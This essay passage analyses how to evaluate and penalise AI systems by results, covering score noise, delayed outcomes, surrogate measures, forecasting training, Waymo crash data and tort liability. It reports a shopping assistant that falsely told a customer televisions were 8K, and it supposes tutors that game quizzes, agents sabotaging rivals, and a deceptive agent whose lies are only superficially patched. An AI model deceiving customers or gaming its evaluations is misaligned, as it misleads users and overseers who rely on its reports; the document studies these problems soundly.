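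One of the settings should in theory have made each model choose the same words every time, but the scores still varied. In one case, two runs of a model were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can cause runs to diverge like this.

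Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs. They used a two-sided test, which requires somewhat more results than the one-sided test above.

The models in that study were well behind the best available in late 2026, but *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar instability in newer ones. Across repeated runs of 50 tasks, one agent's score varied on 18% of the tasks and another's on 46%. An agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time.

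An agent's overall score can be steady even when its individual results are not. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent through the same test five times. The agent's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of less than one point, but 16 of the 32 scenarios produced a mixture of passes and failures. A developer who judged the agent only by its total would miss this inconsistency, which would matter to a customer who cared about one of those 16 scenarios.

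Repeating the same tasks is not as informative as trying new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate luck within a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. If an agent attempts each of *M* tasks *N* times, the variance of its average score is

(*τ*² + *q*/*N*) / *M*

where *τ*² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and *q* is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. More attempts reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as independent would have given 2.5. For judging how the agent would do on other tasks, those 400 results were worth about as much as 47 results from 47 different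 tasks. The figure of 1,740 above likewise assumes 1,740 separate tasks.

### Comparing systems on the same tasks

Some luck affects every system at once. If a website goes down, all the agents that need it will fail. Comparing systems that faced the same conditions removes this shared luck, much as peas can allow for cold weather by comparing their nodules. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) showed that competition between agents is useful in this setting only because other agents' results provide information about the conditions.

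Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied contests in which the worker who produces more gets a larger fixed prize. If each worker's result depends partly on individual luck with variance *σ*² and partly on shared luck with variance *s*², judging one worker alone leaves a total variance of *σ*² + *s*². Comparing two workers removes the shared luck but adds the rival's individual luck, for a total of 2*σ*², so the comparison is less noisy only if *s*² is greater than *σ*². With an individual variance of 1, comparing two workers reduces the total from 5 to 2 if the shared variance is 4, but raises it from 1.5 to 2 if the shared variance is 0.5. Comparing a worker with the average of ten rivals would add much less noise, for a total of 1.1 in both cases.

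For AI systems, much of the shared variation comes from the difficulty of the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 98 simulated retail tasks. The two versions succeeded 64.0% and 67.9% of the time, with standard errors of about four points each, so the scores alone would hardly distinguish them. But because both versions attempted the same tasks, they could be compared task by task, which gave a difference of 3.9 points with a standard error of only 0.8. Getting the same precision with separate tasks for each version would have taken roughly 50 times as many tasks. Two versions of one model probably find the same tasks hard, so comparing task by task is likely to help less with unrelated systems.

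### Where the comparison fails

Comparing two systems' success rates is misleading if one system gets harder tasks. Suppose two identical systems succeed at 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones. If three quarters of the first system's tasks are hard and three quarters of the second's are easy, the first will succeed 35% of the time and the second 65%. Collecting more results would only strengthen the false impression that the second system is better. A company could create this problem by sending its hardest cases to its best system. It can avoid this by giving both systems the same tasks or, where a task can be done only once, by assigning tasks at random.

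Contestants may also collude, although Lazear and Rosen assume that theirs do not. If all the contestants agreed to work less, their ranking could stay the same, and the sanctioner would have no reason to penalise any of them more than before. AI systems might produce a similar result without any agreement, because variants built from the same model may share a fault. Comparing them cancels out shared luck, but it also hides shared faults. If every variant invents legal citations equally often, ranking them will not reveal the problem.

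A contestant can also improve its rank by making a rival do worse. Two coding agents working on the same program might each gain by leaving the other confusing code or withholding a useful discovery. Holmström warns in his lecture that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation. Giving the agents separate projects would prevent most sabotage, but it would also stop them from helping each other.

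Finally, a ranking has a winner even if every contestant is bad. The best of five medical chatbots may still be dangerous. Pea plants have a similar problem, since they penalise mediocre bacteria less when those bacteria fill most of their nodules. A fixed standard avoids this problem. Lazear and Rosen show that it can give workers who don't mind risk the same incentives as competing against a rival. A fixed standard doesn't add a rival's luck to the result, but it also doesn't remove luck that affects every system, so a system may fall below it simply because conditions were bad.

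A developer can get much of the benefit of both methods by keeping an older system unchanged and giving it the same tasks as the new ones. The older system faces the same conditions, and its ability doesn't decline when the rest of the field gets worse. This takes extra computing power, and it works only for tasks that two systems can attempt separately, such as fixing copies of the same program. It wouldn't work for medical treatment, because a patient can't receive two different treatments from the same starting condition.

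### Whether bad luck is a reason for leniency

In Holmström's model, the only reason to weaken payment by results is that the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's actions brings no gain. The principal can let such an agent keep the whole result in return for a fixed fee, and the agent will then choose the right amount of effort without being watched. In the formula from Holmström's lecture, *r* is zero for this agent and the best share is 1, however noisy the results are. This arrangement works only if the agent can afford the fee and absorb the losses.

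The argument about risk doesn't carry over easily to an AI system that its developer can retrain or retire. An employee can refuse a risky contract, so the employer has to make it attractive. A developer doesn't need a model's consent to change its weights or run fewer copies of it. Unless the system has preferences about what happens to it, the developer doesn't have to compensate it for the luck in its results. Noise can still lead the developer to discard a good variant by mistake. That is a reason to collect more results first, but the penalty can still be severe.

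Selection can still make AI systems behave as if they disliked risk. Suppose the number of copies of a variant grows by 50% after a good round and falls by 50% after a bad one. After one of each, the variant has 75% of the copies it started with, even though the average percentage change is zero. A variant whose number of copies stays constant will overtake it. This happens only when luck affects all of a variant's copies together. If each copy has its own luck, good and bad results largely cancel out within each round.

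The developer is a company, and its dislike of risk depends mostly on whether it can spread its losses. Lazear and Rosen assume that workers can't spread the risk of their own careers, while employers can by hiring many workers. A large AI developer is like those employers. If its system attempts a million independent tasks a day and succeeds at 95% of them, the number of successes will typically vary by only about 220 a day. Customers could therefore pay for each success without exposing the developer to much risk.

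A small company with one product and a few large customers can't rely on this averaging, and a run of bad luck might bankrupt it. Averaging doesn't protect even a large developer if one faulty update causes failures for all its customers on the same day, because those failures are not independent. The economists' reason for making payment depend less on results therefore applies mainly to developers with few customers or little money, and to faults that affect many customers at once.

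## Results that arrive late

A sanctioner who needs many results may also have to wait for each one. A sanction reaches the system that earned it only if enough results arrive while people still use that system. Suppose the sanctioner needs *n* results, the system does *r* tasks a day, and each result appears *d* days after the task. The condition is then

*n*/*r* + *d* < *L*

where *L* is the system's life in use, in days. At 100 tasks a day and with a 90-day delay, the 1,740 results needed to tell a 93% system from a 95% one would take 17.4 + 90 days to arrive, or about 107 days.

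Most of this time is delay. A system that did ten times as many tasks a day would still need 92 days, and the total could not fall below 90 days at any rate of work. The worse system keeps working during the delay, and by day 107 it will have done about 10,700 tasks and failed about 215 more of them than the better system would have.

AI developers often release new models faster than this. Anthropic's *Release notes* give the launch dates of its Claude Opus models, from Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The gaps between successive releases were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. A sanctioner who started counting when Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April would have had an answer around 1 August, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. At 100 tasks a day, the sanctioner could finish within a 60-day gap only if each result arrived within about 42 days.

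However, a model can stay in use long after a newer one appears. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 22 January 2027 as the retirement date of Opus 4.5, which is 424 days after its launch, and the later Opus models are due to stay available for at least a year. A business can therefore wait 107 days for a model's results if it keeps using that model, but not if it always switches to the newest one.

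Retirement on a schedule like this isn't a sanction. Anthropic says it retires old models because it needs the capacity to run new ones, so a model with excellent results is retired too.

### What is left to penalise

Cutting a model's resources achieves nothing once it has stopped running, but its records and the model itself may still be useful. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the company's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models. A developer that has kept the weights can run the old model beside the new one to check whether a fault persists, but outside researchers generally can't do this once a model is retired.

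If the successor still has the fault, the developer can retrain or restrict it. The late results show which fault to test for, and without such a test the developer might penalise a successor that doesn't have it. Penalising successors is also a slow form of selection. A model whose work looks good at first and causes harm later will already have been used as much as if it were harmless, so the harmful behaviour becomes less common only if the developer penalises the later models that inherit it. A system that anticipates penalties but doesn't care what happens to its successors would have no reason to behave better.

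The developer can also abandon the **training method**, which may outlast several models. This gives the method's designers a reason to care about results that arrive after launch. But developers often change the data, model size and method together, which makes it hard to tell whether the method was at fault. Thousands of results from one model are also weak evidence of how other models trained the same way would turn out, so for judging the method, the six Opus models are closer to six results than to thousands.

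The **company** usually outlasts both, so a customer could hold back part of the price until the results arrive. A 90-day delay hardly weakens the company's incentive to fix problems before the sale. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 penalty due in 90 days costs it about $98 in today's money. The same penalty due in ten years costs about $39, and by then the company may have gone bankrupt or the people responsible may have left.

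### Early measurements that predict late results

The sanctioner can act before a result arrives by using a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict that result. For example, a tutoring company might judge an AI tutor by its students' quiz scores in October instead of waiting for their exam in June.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as

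*A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

where *A* is the treatment (here, the choice of tutor), *Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *X* is what the company knew about the student beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". For two students with the same background and the same quiz score, knowing which tutor each one used should not help to predict their exam results. If one tutor teaches tricks that work only on the quiz, its students will do worse in June than other students with the same October scores, and the quiz will fail the criterion.

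*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways a surrogate can fail. The treatment may affect the late outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't capture, as when a tutor bores students so much that they stop studying in the spring. Or something unmeasured may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Motivated students do well on both quizzes and exams, so a company that ignores motivation will overestimate how much a better quiz score improves the exam result.

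Using several early measurements makes it less likely that they will all miss an important effect. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining them into a surrogate index. The company would first use the records of past students to find a formula that predicts exam results from early measurements. It would then assign new students to tutors at random, take the same measurements and compare the predicted exam results. Suppose the formula is

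predicted exam score = 20 + 0.6 × quiz score + 2 × weekly hours of study

If students with a new tutor score five points higher on the quiz but study one hour less each week, the predicted gain is one point (3 for the higher quiz scores minus 2 for the lost study time). The tutor would look much better if judged on the quiz alone.

The index relies on three assumptions. The comparison between tutors must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Taken together, the early measurements must satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relationship between those measurements and the exam must also be the same for the new students as for the past ones, an assumption called comparability.

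A surrogate index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early revenue to predict a company's revenue over 18 months, and compared this index with the revenue the company actually received. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were statistically indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. But a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

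Companies also use simpler surrogates. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. If a new feature raises use of an app by 2% in the first week, and such gains have typically halved over time, the estimated long-run gain is 1%.

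### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

Kazeev and Phan suggest that where the outcomes of AI advice can't be observed, evaluators should use proxies that correlate with them. Medicine has a well-known example of why correlation isn't enough. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, which was the reason for giving them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment had succeeded as measured by the proxy.

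The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because too many of the treated patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reports a final count of 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. Those are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high with the drugs, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

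The extra beats predicted death and the drugs reduced the extra beats, yet the drugs increased deaths, which statisticians call a surrogate paradox. A formula fitted to untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also warns against applying the trial's findings to all kinds of heart disease, because the trial's patients were at unusually high risk. Likewise, one failed surrogate doesn't show that all surrogates fail, only that a plausible one can be badly misleading.

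The drugs failed even though nobody had designed them to exploit the surrogate. An AI system trained on a surrogate can learn to exploit it. The tutoring company fits its formula to past students, whose quiz scores differed mainly because some had learned more than others. If it then trains a tutor to raise quiz scores, the training will favour anything that raises them, including drilling students on likely quiz questions. The same score then indicates less knowledge than before. Prentice's criterion and comparability may both fail after training, even if they held when the company chose the quiz.

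The company can limit the damage by using the quiz for provisional decisions and refitting its formula each June. But this correction comes as late as the exam results, and the company may have retrained the tutor by then.

### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Forecasting lets developers train AI systems on late results without waiting for them. A developer can take a question whose answer is already known, such as whether a candidate won last month's election, and give a model only the information available before the event. The model outputs a probability, and the developer scores it against what happened.

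Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. The model received news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability *p*. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best strategy is to state the probability one actually believes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Luck still affects each score, but exaggerating doesn't pay on average.

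The best version of the model also trained on about 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later questions it scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. The betting market did best, at 0.151. In a simulation, bets based on the model's forecasts made a $52 profit on $433 in stakes.

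Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm affected how extreme the model's forecasts were. A standard algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. With two answers per question, this would give the worse answer the same penalty whether it was slightly worse or much worse. After training with this method and no safeguards, the model put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and sometimes gave unlikely events a probability of exactly zero. Without the division, 8% of its forecasts were that extreme, but some of its answers contained gibberish, which the researchers had to penalize separately.

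Other scoring rules penalise confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that gives an event a 0.1% chance loses 6.9 points if it happens, ten times as much as a model that gave it 50%. Under the Brier score, the penalty is only four times as large. They trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

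Using a proper scoring rule may matter more than which one is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several as training rewards. On 965 test questions, every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model, though training on the Brier score or the log score gave the best result on that same score. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards an agent for forecasts of the same event on several dates, so one outcome can be used to score several forecasts. But like repeated attempts at one task, those scores are worth less than the same number from different events.

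Turtel and his co-authors gave their models information that someone else had collected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions, each 7 to 90 days from resolution. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. They present this as beating the best models they tested, but a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions means little, and answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Training did bring the model's stated probabilities closer to how often events happened, and it raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly all.

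Developers can also train models on events that haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer about 500 questions each evening, stored their searches and forecasts, and retrieved the outcomes the next evening to update the models. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training. Even with a one-day delay, the researchers discarded about 36% of the questions because they couldn't retrieve the answers in time. This wastes data and could bias the training if the events that take longest to resolve differ from the rest. Han and colleagues leave longer delays as an open problem.

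Forecasting questions that have already resolved are useful only if the model wasn't trained on their answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that such questions may appear in the text a model was first trained on. A fair test of 90-day forecasts should use forecast dates after that text ends, so the developer must still wait at least 90 days from then for the outcomes. Developers who replace their models every two months may have few long-range questions to train each one on.

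Forecasting also has the advantage that, unlike most AI work, it usually doesn't affect the outcome. Evaluators can therefore use one election result to score any number of models, including ones built after the election. This doesn't work for a new tutor, because past exam results show only how students did with the old one.

### Simulating the outcome

Evaluators can also simulate an answer's results instead of waiting for them. When people rate an AI system's answer before they see the results, the answer can make them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with shopping assistants. One assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

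The alternative adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the consequences, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. The rater sees these consequences before judging the assistant. In most of the experiments, another language model played both the customer and the rater.

The researchers then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. Each participant used one assistant, rated it, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the maximum for buying at the lowest price.

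| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they gave no sign that one assistant was leading people to buy the wrong products.

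One objection is that the simulator becomes a new proxy for real results. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world. The simulator doesn't use the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a product will work well, training will still reward the assistant for recommending it.

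Such mistakes were unlikely in the shopping experiments, because a table listed each product's features and price. Medical advice would be much harder to simulate. A simulator built on what doctors believed before CAST would probably have predicted that drugs that suppress extra heartbeats save lives, and an assistant trained on its predictions would have learned to recommend those drugs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex processes that unfold over a long time.

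Developers can check a simulator by scoring its predictions against real outcomes as they arrive. They have to wait for those outcomes, but they might use the same simulator to train several generations of assistants. Results that come too late to correct one assistant could still improve the training of the next.

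## Rare and severe harm

Some harms are so rare that they may not happen at all while a system is in use. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident once in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer replaces it after 10,000. The chance that it causes no serious accidents before it is replaced is about 90%, so a developer who selects variants by their results will usually treat it as safe.

A clean record puts an upper limit on how often a system is likely to cause harm. If each task has the same probability *p* of causing harm and the tasks are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tasks without harm, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,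 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After 100 operations without a certain complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below 3%.

To show that a system causes harm less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs 300,000 tasks without harm. A pharmacy chatbot with 100 conversations a day would take more than four years to show that it misses a dangerous drug interaction less than once in 50,000 conversations. If one of the 300,000 tasks causes harm, the number needed rises to about 474,000. Safe systems often fail this test. A system whose true rate of harm is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without harm.

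The tasks must also resemble the ones the system will face later, since its results on 300,000 easy questions show little about how it will do on hard ones. If the developer changes the model, the old record may no longer apply.

A single accident can be much better evidence that a system is bad than an ordinary failure is, if bad systems cause accidents many times as often as good ones. But the sanctioner gets this evidence only after the accident has hurt someone.

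### What the driverless car data can show

In their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years to reach that number. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could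 not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Developers released the cars anyway and have accumulated miles in commercial service. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison of deaths because it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of passing RAND's test.

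Injuries are common enough to compare between Waymo and human drivers. The table shows Waymo's crashes and the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
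| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These are the company's own figures, though it publishes the data others need to recalculate them. A separate study supports the main finding. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

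Several comparisons still can't be made reliably. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them, and its cities get little snow. Head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed are too rare to show a clear difference (9 occurred and 13 were expected). Minor crashes are hard to compare because companies report scrapes that people don't. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

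Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without knowing how many miles the cars drove, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files crash reports with the US regulator. But the mix can't show whether a company's cars are safe. Rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and about 17% of those expected from human drivers, yet Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers.

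Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software and hardware, because each version alone has too few crashes to compare. The totals are therefore better evidence about the company than about the version now on the road. A new version could be worse for months without changing the totals much.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it caused, however careful it was, so courts judge it by the result. Under negligence, it must pay only if it took less care than it should have, so courts also judge its conduct. Both rules apply only after harm has happened, so negligence is a form of process evaluation triggered by a bad result.

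The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives that the two rules create. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it would do. The best level of care minimises the total cost to society,

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a serious error causes $1 million of harm. For every 100,000 conversations, the company has three options.

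| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a serious error | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Automatic check against a drug database | $10,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Automatic check and review by a pharmacist | $35,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $45,000 |

The automatic check has the lowest total cost. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the precaution and the harm, so it chooses the check. Under negligence, if the court requires only the check, the company pays $10,000 if it runs the check and expects to pay $50,000 if it doesn't, so it again chooses the check.

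The two rules lead to different amounts of activity. Suppose the company could offer the chatbot in four regions, each with 100,000 conversations a year, where the service is worth $60,000, $40,000, $25,000 and $15,000 before the costs of care and accidents. Under negligence, each region costs the company only $10,000, so it serves all four. Under strict liability, each costs $30,000, so it serves only the first two. The other two regions are worth $40,000 together but cost society $60,000, so serving them is a net loss of $20,000. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* treats this as the main disadvantage of negligence, because a company that takes enough care has no reason to consider the accidents that still happen.

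Strict liability also requires less of the court. To apply negligence correctly, a judge needs most of the numbers in the table. A judge who has never heard of the automatic check might decide that a company without one was careful enough. Under strict liability, the judge has to decide only whether the chatbot caused the harm and how large the harm was, and the company weighs the precautions itself. This is useful with AI systems because their developers usually know far more than a court about what could have prevented an error.

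To simplify the argument, Shavell assumes that the parties don't mind risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. The example also assumes that the company captures the whole value of its service. If patients in the third region gained another $10,000 in benefits that the company couldn't charge for, the service there would be worth $35,000 to society, but the company still wouldn't offer it under strict liability. Driverless taxis could have this problem if their operators had to pay for every crash they caused while human drivers paid only for careless ones. Victims can also prevent some accidents, and full compensation gives them less reason to try. A court can reduce the payment to careless victims, but then it has to judge their conduct.

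### Harm that companies will not pay for

Strict liability works only if the company expects to pay. If the chatbot company has only $250,000, that is the most it can lose in a lawsuit, so going without precautions costs it an expected $12,500 (5% of $250,000). The automatic check would cost it $15,000, with $10,000 for the check itself and an expected $5,000 for the errors that remain. The company therefore skips the check, even though the check would save society $20,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because the defendant can't pay the court's judgment in full.

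Negligence works somewhat better here. A company that runs the check owes nothing for the remaining errors, so it would rather pay $10,000 for the check than skip it and pay an expected $12,500. But a company with only $150,000 would skip the check under either rule.

Harm that victims can't trace has a similar effect. If only one patient in four can show that the chatbot caused the injury, a $1 million harm costs the company $250,000 on average, and under strict liability even a rich company will skip the check. Tracing may be easier for AI than for some other hazards. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil contrasts AI with greenhouse gases because many AI harms will be traceable to a particular system and the company that trained or deployed it. But if an AI system made thousands of decisions slightly worse, it would still be hard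 to prove its effect on any one of them.

Nobody could sue if an AI system caused human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might still bankrupt the company responsible or leave no working courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could feasibly be compensated. If so, a company that pays in full for every ordinary accident would still pay for only a small part of the expected harm it creates.

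### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

A legislature can require companies to insure themselves for more than they own. If the chatbot company must buy $1 million of insurance, an insurer that charges only for expected harm will set the premium at $50,000 without the automatic check and $20,000 with it. The $30,000 saving is three times the cost of the check, so the company buys the check even if it has almost no assets.

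This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company runs the check, which is itself a form of inspection. Without inspection, the insurer must rely on past claims. Driverless cars already have a useful claims record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Insurers have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and Weil accepts that no plausible policy could cover the largest catastrophes.

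Weil would require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, as measured before deployment or predicted before training. A company that couldn't get an affordable policy could not go ahead. This would help even if the company's managers thought the danger was imaginary, because they would also have to convince an insurer. The restriction would then be based on a forecast made before the system had produced any results.

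Weil proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for harms that insurance can't cover. Suppose a company's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million a year. The same fault has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident that a court can handle. If the court adds $1 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company's expected punitive damages are $100 million a year, the same as its expected payment for the catastrophe if it were able to pay.

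If the chance of a small accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 10%, the court would have to add $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil concedes in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the scheme would not work well if companies expect few warning accidents. The scheme also requires a court to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error would make the penalty ten times too large or too small.

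A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If an AI agent lied to customers, for example, its developer could block the lies that led to lawsuits without removing the agent's tendency to deceive. Weil recognises this as a Goodhart problem. His formula would give heavy weight to how far the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. The developer would then owe less in punitive damages for accidents it could prevent with a superficial fix. But a court would need expert evidence about how the system works to apply the formula, so strict liability would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

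These problems support combining liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that using both is generally better, since some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay in full. Scholars agree less about which should lead. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects three other scholars' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. It argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. This argument is persuasive for harms that come with frequent warnings, but if no smaller accidents precede a catastrophe, courts have no harm to penalize until it happens.

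### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Because near misses are more common than accidents, a sanctioner can learn from them sooner. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and pharmacists catch 49 out of 50 such answers before anyone acts on them. Patients are then harmed once in 50,000 conversations. The sanctioner would need 150,000 conversations without harm to show that the harm rate is no higher than that, but only 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer to show that such answers are no more common than 1 in 1,000.

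The shortcut works only if the pharmacists keep catching the same share of the chatbot's errors. If they become less attentive, they will report fewer near misses while more patients come to harm. A sanctioner who saw only the reports would think the chatbot had improved.

Waymo's data show that the ratio of minor to serious events can differ between human drivers and an AI system. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every one that causes serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The ratio is rough, partly because Waymo adjusts the human figure for injury crashes to include unreported ones but doesn't adjust the figure for serious crashes. Estimating serious harm from the more frequent crashes gave too high a number here, but it could give too low a number for another system.

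Incident counts also mean little without a measure of how much people use the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incident reports about driverless cars with the miles driven in California. Incidents per month rose slightly while incidents per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. Its rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is not comparable with a human crash rate, because the database included near misses, software faults and incidents outside California.

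Another weakness of basing penalties on near misses is that often only the people or systems involved know about them. Punishing those who report a near miss gives others a reason to keep quiet. IIHS notes that many drivers don't report even actual crashes, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

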